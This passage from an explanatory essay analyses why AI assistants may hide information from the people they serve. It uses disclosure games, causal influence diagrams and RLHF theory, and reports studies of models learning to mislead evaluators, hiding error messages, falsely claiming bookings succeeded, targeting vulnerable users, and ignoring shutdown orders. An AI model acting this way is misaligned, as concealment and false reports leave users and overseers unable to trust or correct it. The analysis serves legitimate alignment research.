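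In Milgrom's proof, the salesman can always prove the whole truth, so he will report something else only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the truth would. But a buyer who draws correct conclusions can't overestimate on average, so her estimate must equal the truth every time. The salesman therefore reveals everything that matters to the buyer in every sequential equilibrium (roughly, one in which the buyer responds sensibly to any report, expected or not). This holds for a salesman who cares only about sales, so even severe misalignment need not leave the buyer ignorant.

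The proof has a number of requirements, and an assistant could easily fail to meet one.

She has to know that the assistant has the benchmark. Suppose it has one only half the time and can't prove when it doesn't. Silence is then partly innocent. If x is her estimate of u after silence, the assistant hides any benchmark below x, so x must satisfy

x = (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · x²/2) / (1/2 + x/2).

The solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The assistant conceals the benchmark in about 41% of the cases where it has one. Milgrom mentions this kind of extension but doesn't pursue it.

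She must also have time to take in all the facts. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that everything he left out is no better than the worst fact he reported, so she isn't fooled, but she learns less than she could. An assistant that condenses fifty test results into three bullet points is in the salesman's position.

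Then she has to respond to better news with a bigger purchase, which she doesn't do in the yes-or-no game. An assistant that can prove u could stay silent whenever u is within b of zero and prove u otherwise. After silence, she estimates the average u at 0 and approves by default. The assistant gains nothing by proving that an action has a small positive u, because she already approves it. So the assistant's best signal is still an equilibrium even though all its evidence is verifiable. In another equilibrium, she treats silence as bad news and refuses, and the assistant proves every good action. How she interprets silence determines which equilibrium she gets, and a designer could influence that by having the interface state that unsupported requests count as bad.

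Finally, she has to be suspicious of the assistant's silence and know which way the assistant wants to sway her. If she reads nothing into the silence, she won't correct for what the assistant leaves out. She also can't read silence as bad news if she doesn't know whether the assistant wants her to book more hours or fewer.

### What a causal diagram can show

All these calculations require numbers that a designer may not have. A less demanding approach is to draw a diagram of what affects what and infer the incentives from its arrows. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) do this in *Agent Incentives* with *causal influence diagrams*, which have nodes for the agent's decision, its utility, and the other relevant variables.

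In the installation case, the assistant's choice about logging affects what the researcher sees, which affects whether she launches, which affects the assistant's payoff:

logging choice → what she sees → launch → payoff.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if influencing that variable, apart from the decision's other effects, would change the agent's expected payoff. To test for this, we take the agent's best plan and calculate its expected payoff if only that variable behaved as though the agent had decided differently. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the utility. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gave an earlier version of the idea, meant to correct definitions that had counted variables the agent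 couldn't influence.

The path through what she sees is there whether or not the assistant earns a bonus, but the numbers behind it differ:

| Bonus k | Best choice | Payoff from it | Payoff if only her screen behaved as under the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | logging on | 7 | 1 |
| 20 | either | 21 | 21 |
| 30 | logging off | 31 | 28 |

With no bonus, the assistant has an incentive to control what she sees in order to inform her. With a bonus of 30, it has an incentive to control it in order to keep her uninformed. With a bonus of exactly 20, it has neither incentive, even though the path is still in the diagram. The diagram is the same in all three rows because it shows which variables influence the payoff, but not how. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't compare the strength of different incentives. For the same reason, the results don't show an incentive's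 direction.

A missing path is more informative than a present one, because if no path runs through what she sees, the assistant can't gain by manipulating what she sees, whatever the numbers are. Everitt and colleagues use this to redesign a system that recommends posts and might otherwise polarise its users to make their clicks more predictable. They reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original opinions, so it no longer gains by changing those opinions.

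The same repair would work on the installation assistant. Its designers could reward it based on a separate model's prediction of what a fully informed researcher would do, instead of on what this researcher does. It would then gain nothing by hiding the log from her, but also nothing by turning it on.

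## What changes when the assistant is scored on what the human believes?

Developers have trained many assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Evaluators choose the better of two outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Emmons and colleagues note that RLHF can count as a method for solving assistance games, since the assistant learns what people value from what they do. But an evaluator's choice can't reflect a failure she missed, so the assistant's score depends on how well she *thinks* things went.

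### Rating a missing log

Suppose the installation is equally likely to succeed or fail, and the assistant sees the result before it decides whether to show the researcher the log. She gives a rating of 1 if the log shows success, 0 if it shows failure, and x if she sees no log. An assistant that maximises her rating hides every failure if x is above 0 and shows every success if x is below 1.

If she doesn't treat a missing log as evidence, she sets x at 0.5, the prior chance of success. The assistant then shows the successes, hides the failures and gets an average score of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, although half its installations are broken. If she knows that it hides failures, x falls to 0, and hiding a failure earns no more than showing it. Similarly, when an informed party can prove what it knows, others treat its silence as bad news, so it gains nothing by hiding bad news.

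For an assistant paid by the true outcome, what matters is what she does next. Suppose a working installation is worth 1 to her and a broken one 0, and a repair that always works costs her 0.6. If she sees a failure, she pays for the repair and ends up with 0.4 instead of 0. If the log is missing and she thinks the odds are even, she leaves the machine alone, because that is worth 0.5 and the repair only 0.4. If she gives her rating before she decides about the repair, the averages are:

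| Assistant's policy | Her view of a missing log | Rating | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows every log | (never missing) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| hides failures | even odds | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| hides failures | certain failure | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If she draws no conclusion from a missing log, the assistant scored on the outcome gains 0.2 by showing her the failures, while the assistant scored on her rating loses 0.25.

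Her rating is the probability she gives to success, so the assistant's payoff is linear in her belief. As long as her beliefs are calibrated, no signal changes the assistant's average payoff, which is why the ratings in the first and last rows are equal. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that if an evaluator knows the assistant's policy and reasons perfectly, her average estimate equals the true average value. They call this case unrealistic because she could then give correct feedback without seeing anything.

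Even a calibrated evaluator may not stop the assistant from hiding individual failures, because a log, like the benchmark earlier, can be missing for an innocent reason. If one log in ten is lost by accident and the assistant hides every failure, x is about 0.09, so hiding a failure still scores slightly higher than showing it.

In RLHF, x may also be slow to fall. The reward model learned from past ratings, so even if evaluators become suspicious of missing logs, it gives them the old score until the developer collects new ratings and retrains it.

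### What RLHF maximises

Lang and colleagues write s for everything that happens in one run of a task, G(s) for the run's true value to the evaluator, and O(s) for what she sees of it. Her belief B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability she gives to each run s′ after seeing O(s). Her estimate of the run's value is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum covers all possible runs s′.

When she compares two runs, she usually prefers the one with the higher estimate, and the logarithm of the odds that she prefers s₁ to s₂ is β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)). With enough comparisons, a developer can work out these differences, and so recover G_obs up to a constant. If the developer assumes that she saw everything, he mistakes G_obs for G. He then trains the assistant to find the policy π with the highest

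J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)]

instead of the highest J(π) = E[G(s)], where both averages are over the runs that π produces.

For each run, let E⁺ be the amount by which she overestimates its value and E⁻ the amount by which she underestimates it, so that at least one of them is zero. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

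- *Deceptive inflation*: the average of E⁺ is higher, and so is J_obs. The assistant looks better because she overestimates it more.
- *Overjustification*: the average of E⁻ is lower, and so is J. The assistant corrects an unfavourable impression at the expense of the result.

Overjustification is the less obvious fault, since the human ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues illustrate it with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. If the student spends the whole hour describing last week's work in detail, the adviser learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

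Their Theorem 4.5 covers cases where what she sees depends only on what happened, without noise. If the truly best policy isn't the best-looking one, and the best-looking one isn't truly best, then the best-looking policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the identity G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaged over runs, J_obs − J equals the average of E⁺ minus the average of E⁻. Replacing the truly best policy with the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so J_obs − J increases. That can happen only if she overestimates more or underestimates less on average.

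### Hidden error messages

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can add an instruction to its command that discards error messages. If it hides a failure this way, the log looks as though the assistant stopped after the drivers, and the human loses a further r because she dislikes having failures hidden.

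Let h be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. She values the log at 1 − h(5 + r), and a visible failure at 1 − 5 = −4. Discarding error messages therefore looks better than normal logging whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

At r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure four times in five still rewards the trick. Their formulas give these averages at r = 1, first for an installation that works half the time and an evaluator with h = 0.5, then for one that works one time in ten and an evaluator with h = 0.9:

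| Plan after the drivers | Looks worth (h = 0.5) | Is worth | Looks worth (h = 0.9) | Is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | −2 | 1 | −4.4 | 1 |
| install, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| install, discard errors | 4.5 | 3 | −2.86 | −3.4 |

In the first case, training selects the plan that discards errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the best plan is to stop, but this evaluator is suspicious enough to mistake stopping for a cover-up. Training instead selects an attempt that fails nine times in ten, because the evaluator can see from the log that the assistant hid nothing. This is overjustification, so developers can't solve the problem just by telling evaluators to be more suspicious.

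Too much trust can be worse. In a second example, the assistant installs Python and then perhaps NumPy, a numerical library, and normal logging prints nothing if NumPy installs successfully. Attempting NumPy works half the time and brings the total expected value to 3, compared with 1 for stopping after Python. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a quiet log means success, stopping, which also leaves a quiet log, looks worth 5.5 to her, so the assistant learns to skip NumPy. If she is only 10% sure, it learns to print a long log that she doesn't want to read.

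Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated evaluator, and the assistant's behaviour switched at the predicted thresholds in all but four of the settings they tried. They also tried a learner that accounted for what the evaluator had seen and believed. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. It failed on the hidden errors because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have discarded error messages, so the evaluator's ratings can't be used to infer how she values the two separately. The method also requires the developer to know the evaluator's beliefs, which the experimenters could specify because she was simulated.

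### Evaluators with three minutes

An evaluator with too little time can also miss things in plain view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people and 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to pick the right answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to judge whether it was correct. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

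For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained one model on a reward learned from people's judgements of such arguments, and another on a reward learned from votes at Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code. All the figures below are percentages, and the last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training:

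| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than chance after training. They were still trying, since they used the full three minutes per question both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. The question-answering models had learned to present invented or selectively quoted evidence more convincingly. The programming model had learned to write code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests while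 failing others.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less. This comparison is the closest experimental counterpart to the difference between J and J_obs. It suggests that the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

### Users who can't see the booking fail

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was small and had already been through safety training. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that only the assistant sees. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over a few rounds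 of training, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to act as though it had never tried to book.

Williams and colleagues then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Such a filter changes which forms of concealment are rewarded, but it can leave the assistant with a reason to conceal.

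In a setting where people discussed their problems as they might with a therapist, only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so we can't tell from the results how common such behaviour is among real assistants. The results do show that ordinary training on ratings can produce these strategies when they lead to higher ratings.

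### Rating after the outcome

If the problem is that people rate too early, developers could wait to collect ratings until the outcome is known. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products and a customer who has to ask about them. The customer gets 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something that lacks a required feature, and up to 1, depending on the price, for buying something suitable.

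Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers simulated them. After each conversation, a language model simulated the customer's decision and its outcome, then rated the assistant. An assistant can't improve this rating by raising false hopes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the customer about the product.

Two hundred people then shopped with an assistant trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given with hindsight:

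| | Immediate ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they knew the outcome, but those who used the first one would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

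Rating an assistant in hindsight helps only with what the person eventually learns. In this study, only people who bought a product found out whether it met their needs. An assistant that talked someone out of a good purchase would therefore have escaped blame, as would Williams and colleagues' assistant when it talked users out of a trip. In the installation case, a rating given after the experiment would reflect a hidden failure only if the researcher had launched.

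### Incentive or habit?

In all these experiments, the training score gave the model an incentive to conceal. But such training can produce either a model that works out what the human will see and conceals when it gains by doing so, or one that habitually reports good news whether or not it gains. Wen and colleagues and *RLHS* compare different models trained on different scores, so their comparisons don't separate incentive from habit. To do that, researchers would have to take one trained model, change what the human can see or how she rates, and check whether its reports change.

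Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, come closer to the question by comparing what a model claims with what it appears to believe. Using the same shopping task, they varied what the assistant knew about a feature the customer wanted. After training on immediate satisfaction, it claimed the product had the feature far more often:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature, before training | After training |
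|---|---|---|
| product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

They estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it was no longer committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. They call this indifference to truth, as distinct from systematic lying, in which the model's claims would contradict its beliefs. The pattern fits both a habit of saying yes and an incentive to say it, since a customer who can't check will be pleased by a yes in all three cases.

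The selective behaviour that Williams and colleagues found looks more like a response to incentives, because the same model behaved differently with different users. But the model could have learned a separate habit for each kind of user. Its written reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right, because the model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and such reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

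Lang and colleagues cited OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 model, as evidence that it sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. Newer work documents concealment in agents that use software tools. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that most of the agents it tested hid failed downloads from the user, and made up answers if a later step needed the missing file. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro deleted no emails because it had used up its quota, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a user had requested on Spotify, gave up on the removals, and reported only the additions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases in which users reported that an agent had misstated what it did. This evidence shows that agents give false accounts of their work, but it doesn't explain why they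 do so.

*DecepEval* (2026) varies the incentive directly. In one of its coding tasks, the prompt warns the agent that honestly reporting that the code is unmodified will bring an immediate penalty, and the recipient sees only the final report. Under this kind of pressure, agents reported progress that contradicted what they had observed. But some prompts also urged the agent to report success, so the agents may have been following an instruction rather than avoiding a penalty.

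The best evidence for habit comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which measured how often agents state values that their tools never returned. Agents did this 10.17% of the time even with a neutral prompt that said nothing about tool output. The rate depended mostly on how the tool failed. Under the neutral prompt, agents invented a value in 30.2% of cases when the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, compared with about 1% when it returned an explicit error. An agent trying to hide failures would have at least as much reason to hide the explicit ones, so most of these inventions look like a habit of filling gaps. Developers can reduce them by making tools flag every failure clearly. That wouldn't help with an agent like the booking assistant, which received an explicit error and had learned that mentioning it lowered its rating.

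## Which differences in belief make the assistant want the human uninformed?

An assistant that wants only what the human wants, and isn't scored on her impressions, may still hide a true test result from her. It uses its own beliefs to judge what she would gain from knowing the result, and its beliefs can differ from hers.

Suppose she has to decide whether to act. Acting is worth +1 in a good state of the world and −1 in a bad one, and declining is worth 0. The assistant puts the chance of a good state at 0.8 and she puts it at 0.55. Each knows the other's estimate. If she learns nothing more, she acts, which both favour.

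A test that is right 60% of the time would change this. After a bad result, her probability falls to 0.22/0.49, or about 0.45, so she declines. The assistant's probability falls only to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, so it would still act. The expected payoffs before anyone sees the result are:

| What she sees | When she acts | Payoff by the assistant's beliefs | Payoff by hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | always | 0.6 | 0.10 |
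| test that is right 60% of the time | after a good result | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| test that is right 80% of the time | after a good result | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| the true state | in the good state | 0.8 | 0.55 |

The assistant therefore prefers to withhold the weak test but would share proof with her. In this example, it wants to hide any test whose accuracy lies between the two players' probabilities, 55% and 80%. A test with accuracy below 55% can't change her decision, and one above 80% would change the assistant's mind too.

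Disagreement can also make the assistant more willing to inform her. If her probability were 0.45, she would decline without the test and act after a good result. By the assistant's beliefs, showing her the 60% test would then raise the payoff from 0 to 0.4. Although she now disagrees with the assistant even more, it gains from showing her the same test because her default is now the choice it thinks is wrong.

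### Different priors and different utilities

Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, extend Kamenica and Gentzkow's analysis to people who start with different beliefs. Their condition for full disclosure always holds when the assistant and the person share a utility, because both agree about the best action in every state. It holds whatever her prior is, provided she hasn't ruled out a state that might be the true one.

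Partial evidence is different because it doesn't remove their disagreement about how likely the good state is. The assistant's odds on a good state start at 4 to 1 and hers at 11 to 9, so its odds are about 3.3 times hers. Any evidence they both see and interpret the same way multiplies both odds by the same number, which leaves that ratio unchanged. Strong evidence still makes them agree about what to do by pushing both probabilities to the same side of 1/2.

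Alonso and Câmara also show that we can rewrite a difference in priors as a difference in utility. We give the assistant her probabilities and multiply its payoff in each state by the ratio of its old probability to hers. Acting is then worth 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45, in the good state and −0.2/0.45, or about −0.44, in the bad one. An assistant with these payoffs and her beliefs would hide the same tests. The ratios are positive, so they never change which action is best in a given state, whereas a large enough launch bonus does.

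When the utilities differ as well, the assistant can exploit the difference in beliefs. In one of Alonso and Câmara's examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals his estimate of its value. The value is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Without a test, the effort is 1.7. The politician expects full disclosure to reduce it to 1.1, but she expects a test that reveals only whether the value is 1.5 to raise it to 1.8. If the value isn't 1.5, the bureaucrat concludes that it is probably 2, while the politician is nearly sure that it is 1.

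Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people disagree, each expects a more informative experiment to bring the other's belief closer to his own prior on average. This holds for the 60% test, which the assistant expects to raise her probability from 0.55 to about 0.56. The assistant still prefers that she not see the test, because her average belief matters less to it than how often her probability falls below 1/2.

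### An adviser who disagrees

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's utility but not her opinion, and who can withhold evidence but can't forge it. Their model can be applied to the researcher who books computing time. She expects a job to need 10 hours and the assistant expects 14, and each belief is a normal distribution with a variance of 8. Both have a loss equal to the squared difference between the hours she books and the hours the job needs.

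A benchmark gives a reading of the job's length, with an error whose variance is also 8. She then books halfway between the reading and 10, while the assistant would book halfway between the reading and 14, so their disagreement falls from 4 hours to 2. In general, an initial disagreement of μ shrinks to (1 − ρ)μ, where ρ is the share of the reading's total variance that comes from the job rather than from error. At ρ = 0.9 they would differ by 0.4 hours, and with a perfect benchmark they would agree and the assistant would have nothing to hide.

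Now suppose the benchmark works only half the time and she can't tell whether it worked. In equilibrium, the assistant withholds every reading between about 1 and 9 hours. She expects this, so when it reports nothing she books about 9.5 hours instead of 10. Her suspicion lowers the booking even when the benchmark really failed, which Che and Kartik call the prejudicial effect.

An assistant that agreed with her about the job, but wanted her to book 2 hours more than it needed, would withhold exactly the same readings, so we can't tell from what an assistant hides whether its beliefs or its utility differ from hers. The two assistants differ in how much they want evidence in the first place. If she is going to see the reading anyway, the assistant with different beliefs expects the benchmark to cut its loss by 16, from 24 to 8, while the one with a different utility expects a cut of only 4,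 from 12 to 8. The first expects to gain more because it alone expects the evidence to support its view.

Che and Kartik conclude that, if finding evidence takes effort, a decision-maker does best with an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly. Such an adviser searches harder and, when the disagreement is small, hides very little. This result depends on her making the decision herself. If the assistant could book the hours itself, it would have nobody to persuade, and the benchmark would be worth only 4 to it. If the chance of finding evidence is fixed, an adviser who agrees with her is best.

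### Misjudging how often she errs

The assistant can also be wrong about the human. A correct model of her mistakes can justify giving her less information, as with the manual and the summary, but a wrong model can lead the assistant to withhold information when doing so doesn't help her.

Let both players agree that the state is good with probability p, and keep the payoffs of +1 and −1. If she knows nothing more, she acts, which is worth 2p − 1. If she learns the state, she makes the wrong choice with probability ε. She then gets p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε on average. The assistant conceals the state when 2p − 1 is more than p − ε, which means when it believes that

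ε > 1 − p.

Suppose p = 0.9 and she errs 2% of the time, but the assistant thinks she errs 20%. It expects an informed choice to be worth 0.70 and an uninformed one 0.80, so it conceals. An informed choice would have been worth 0.88, so concealment loses 0.08.

When bad states are rare, even a small overestimate of her error rate can lead the assistant to conceal. At p = 0.99, it conceals if it thinks she errs more than 1% of the time. The threshold also rises with the loss from acting in the bad state, because keeping her uninformed exposes her to that loss. At p = 0.9, increasing the loss from 1 to 9 would raise the threshold from 10% to 50%.

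The mistake is hard to correct, because an assistant that always conceals never finds out how she chooses when informed. A trial of ten informed choices would help, because ten choices without an error are nearly eight times as likely if she errs 2% of the time as if she errs 20% of the time. By the assistant's estimate, the trial loses 0.1 per choice, or 1 in total. That loss can be worthwhile if the assistant thinks it might be wrong about her and expects hundreds more decisions. An assistant that is certain of the 20% figure has no reason to run the trial and wouldn't learn from the result.

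### Misjudging what she values

A wrong belief about her values doesn't by itself give the assistant a reason to conceal. If the assistant agrees with her about the world and trusts her to choose well by her own values, it expects her to do at least as well with more information, whatever those values are. A reason to conceal can arise when she makes a choice that the assistant can't explain by what it believes her values to be, because it may then attribute the choice to error.

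In the earlier case with p = 0.9, suppose one in five of the proposals the assistant considers good would expose her private files. Acting on these is worth −1 to her, but the assistant's model of her values omits privacy. When she knows the details, she correctly rejects these proposals along with the truly bad ones and accepts the rest. The assistant sees her reject a fifth of the proposals it considers good. It calculates that she gets 0.72 with the details and would get 0.80 without them, so it starts to leave them out. Her real payoff without them is 0.72 − 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.44.

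*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such gaps affect obedience. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to act, and the robot chooses whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the robot infers the weights from her orders. The paper proves that the best robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it can do better by acting on what it infers she wants, provided its model is right.

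In their simulations, each choice had ten possible actions and the human's reward depended on ten features. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often, and could earn less than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. The same advice should apply when an assistant decides whether to inform the human. If its model included privacy with an unknown weight, it would learn from her refusals that she cares about privacy, and would have no reason to think her careless.

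They also prove that a wrong estimate of her reliability doesn't change which action a robot chooses if it uses maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights θ that make her orders most probable. In their formula, a larger β means a less reliable human, and her orders depend only on θ/β. A robot that assumes twice the true β infers weights twice as large, so it ranks the actions in the same order.

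This result carries over to information if she is equally reliable whatever she sees. The assistant still predicts her choices correctly, because they too depend on θ/β, and doubling every payoff doesn't change which display looks best. But the result no longer holds if the assistant already knows how large the stakes are, as it did when the payoffs were +1 and −1. It also fails if the assistant compares a display's value with the time she would spend reading it, because only the value is inflated. The result doesn't cover Milli and colleagues' optimal robot, which combines her orders with a prior over θ.

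To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the first ten orders unconditionally and check, for each, whether it would have obeyed after inferring the human's values from that order alone. A maximum-likelihood robot would nearly always obey, unless no values in its model could make the order the best choice. If the robot would often have disobeyed, it goes on obeying after the tenth order. In the simulations, this raised the reward of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others.

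An assistant that decides what to show the human would need to begin with a period of full disclosure, because once it leaves out details about private files, she approves everything and its model appears to predict her perfectly.

### When the assistant is sure and wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot has an incentive to defer to the human because it knows its estimate of her utility may be wrong. Carey objects that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that a programming error could easily leave something out.

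In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to her and a safe alternative is worth 1. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the action is worth either 2 or −50. One assistant in ten has the sign wrong and values the action at 2 + 52θ. This faulty assistant prefers the action whatever θ is, so it ignores her orders. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain in all other cases combined. Letting her order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty assistant ignores that order too.

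Carey says that, with a trivial modification, a wrong prior would cause the same problems. Suppose the assistant has the right formula and knows that she gives the right order 99.5% of the time. When she orders the safe alternative, the assistant should comply if its probability for θ = 1 after the order is at least 1/52. But if its prior for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 10,000, it decides that her order was probably a slip, and she loses 50.

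An assistant that dismisses her objections as mistakes will also expect her to misuse the facts that lead her to object. Evidence from her would eventually change its mind if the prior is merely too low, but not if the prior is zero or the formula is wrong.

As a remedy, Carey prefers a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and that programmers can verify separately. In his example, the human can then get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe alternative first and a shutdown later. The remedy fails if the assistant can avoid the states in which the module works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also relies on more than uncertainty. It specifies a small set of utilities meant to guarantee that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of the partially observable off-switch game.

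The informational counterpart of Carey's module is a log that reaches the researcher without passing through the assistant. It has a similar weakness, because the assistant may be able to do the work with a tool that isn't logged.

### When she has nothing left to teach it

Uncertainty makes an assistant defer only if her decision would reduce that uncertainty, so even an assistant with a good model may stop deferring once it has learned all it can from her. Critics call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. The earlier action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 or −20 with probability 0.3. If the doubt is about how she will feel in ten years, she can't judge that any better than the assistant can. It already knows what she will say and has taken that into account, so it expects 1 from acting even if she tells it to stop.

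Milli and colleagues' results follow the same logic. As their robot's estimate of the person's values approaches the truth, it obeys her only when her order is the best one. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves recognised. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, then learn that information before deciding.

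The incentive to inform her is more durable because it depends on what she doesn't know. In the launch example, even an assistant that knows her values perfectly gains 6 by telling her what is in the log, as long as the launch is her decision. But an assistant that plans to act against her wishes has a reason to hide the plan. In the ten-year example, she would stop the action if she heard about it, so the assistant expects to gain 1 by not telling her.

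### When she misjudges the assistant

The calibration results of Emmons and colleagues hold only if the human knows the assistant's policy or at least has calibrated guesses about it. Someone whose guesses are wrong may trust the assistant too much or too little.

Suppose an assistant lists only the faults that affect today's launch, and the researcher reuses the list for another launch next week. There is a 10% chance that an unlisted fault affects that launch, which would make it worth −20 instead of 10. If she knows that the list is partial, she runs a check that lowers her payoff by 0.5, and gets 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 on average. If she thinks it is complete, she launches without checking and gets 9 − 2 = 7. A full list would have taken longer to read, which would have lowered her payoff by 1 and left her with 8. An assistant that assumes she knows the list is partial expects it to leave her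 0.5 better off than the full list, when it actually leaves her 1 worse off. If the assistant knew about her mistake, it would show her the full list or, better still, add a line telling her that the short one is partial.

Distrust can instead give the assistant a reason to hide something true. Suppose it finds a minor fault that reduces the value of a launch from 10 to 9. It reports faults accurately, but she suspects it of playing them down, and thinks that half of the faults it calls minor are serious enough to make a launch worth −20. If it reports this one, she expects (9 − 20)/2 = −5.5 from launching and cancels. If it keeps quiet, she launches and gets 9. An assistant that shares her utility and knows about her suspicion therefore does best to hide the fault, though doing so partly justifies her distrust. Showing her the log entry could avoid this, because she could then judge the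 fault for herself.

### Who is right?

An assistant's beliefs may differ from the human's simply because it knows more. In the opening example, both players could have started at 0.55, and then the assistant alone could have seen a favourable result from a test that is right about 77% of the time. That would raise its probability to 0.8. Alonso and Câmara note that if the receiver doesn't realise the sender has private information, the sender will choose a signal as though the two openly disagreed.

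The assistant expects the human to get 0.6 if it hides the weak test and 0.4 if it shows it, whether its 0.8 probability that the state is good comes from good evidence or a bad prior. Hiding the test actually helps her if the state is good in more than 60% of such cases, and hurts her if it is good in fewer. If her own estimate of 55% is right, she loses 0.05 on average when the assistant hides the test.

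An assistant that has private evidence can share it along with the weak test's result. If the human sees the earlier favourable result and then a bad result from the weak test, her probability is about 0.73, the same as the assistant's, and she still acts. By the assistant's estimate, sharing both results gives an expected utility of 0.6, the same as hiding both, so it loses nothing by informing her.

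But the assistant may not be able to state its reasons. A model trained on millions of cases may make a well-founded judgment that it can't trace to any of them. Even when it can give reasons, she has to spend time on them and understand them. If she distrusts its reports, she may also distrust its explanations, unless she can check them against the original data. And an assistant with a different utility could select which reasons to give her, as Milgrom's salesman selects which facts to report.

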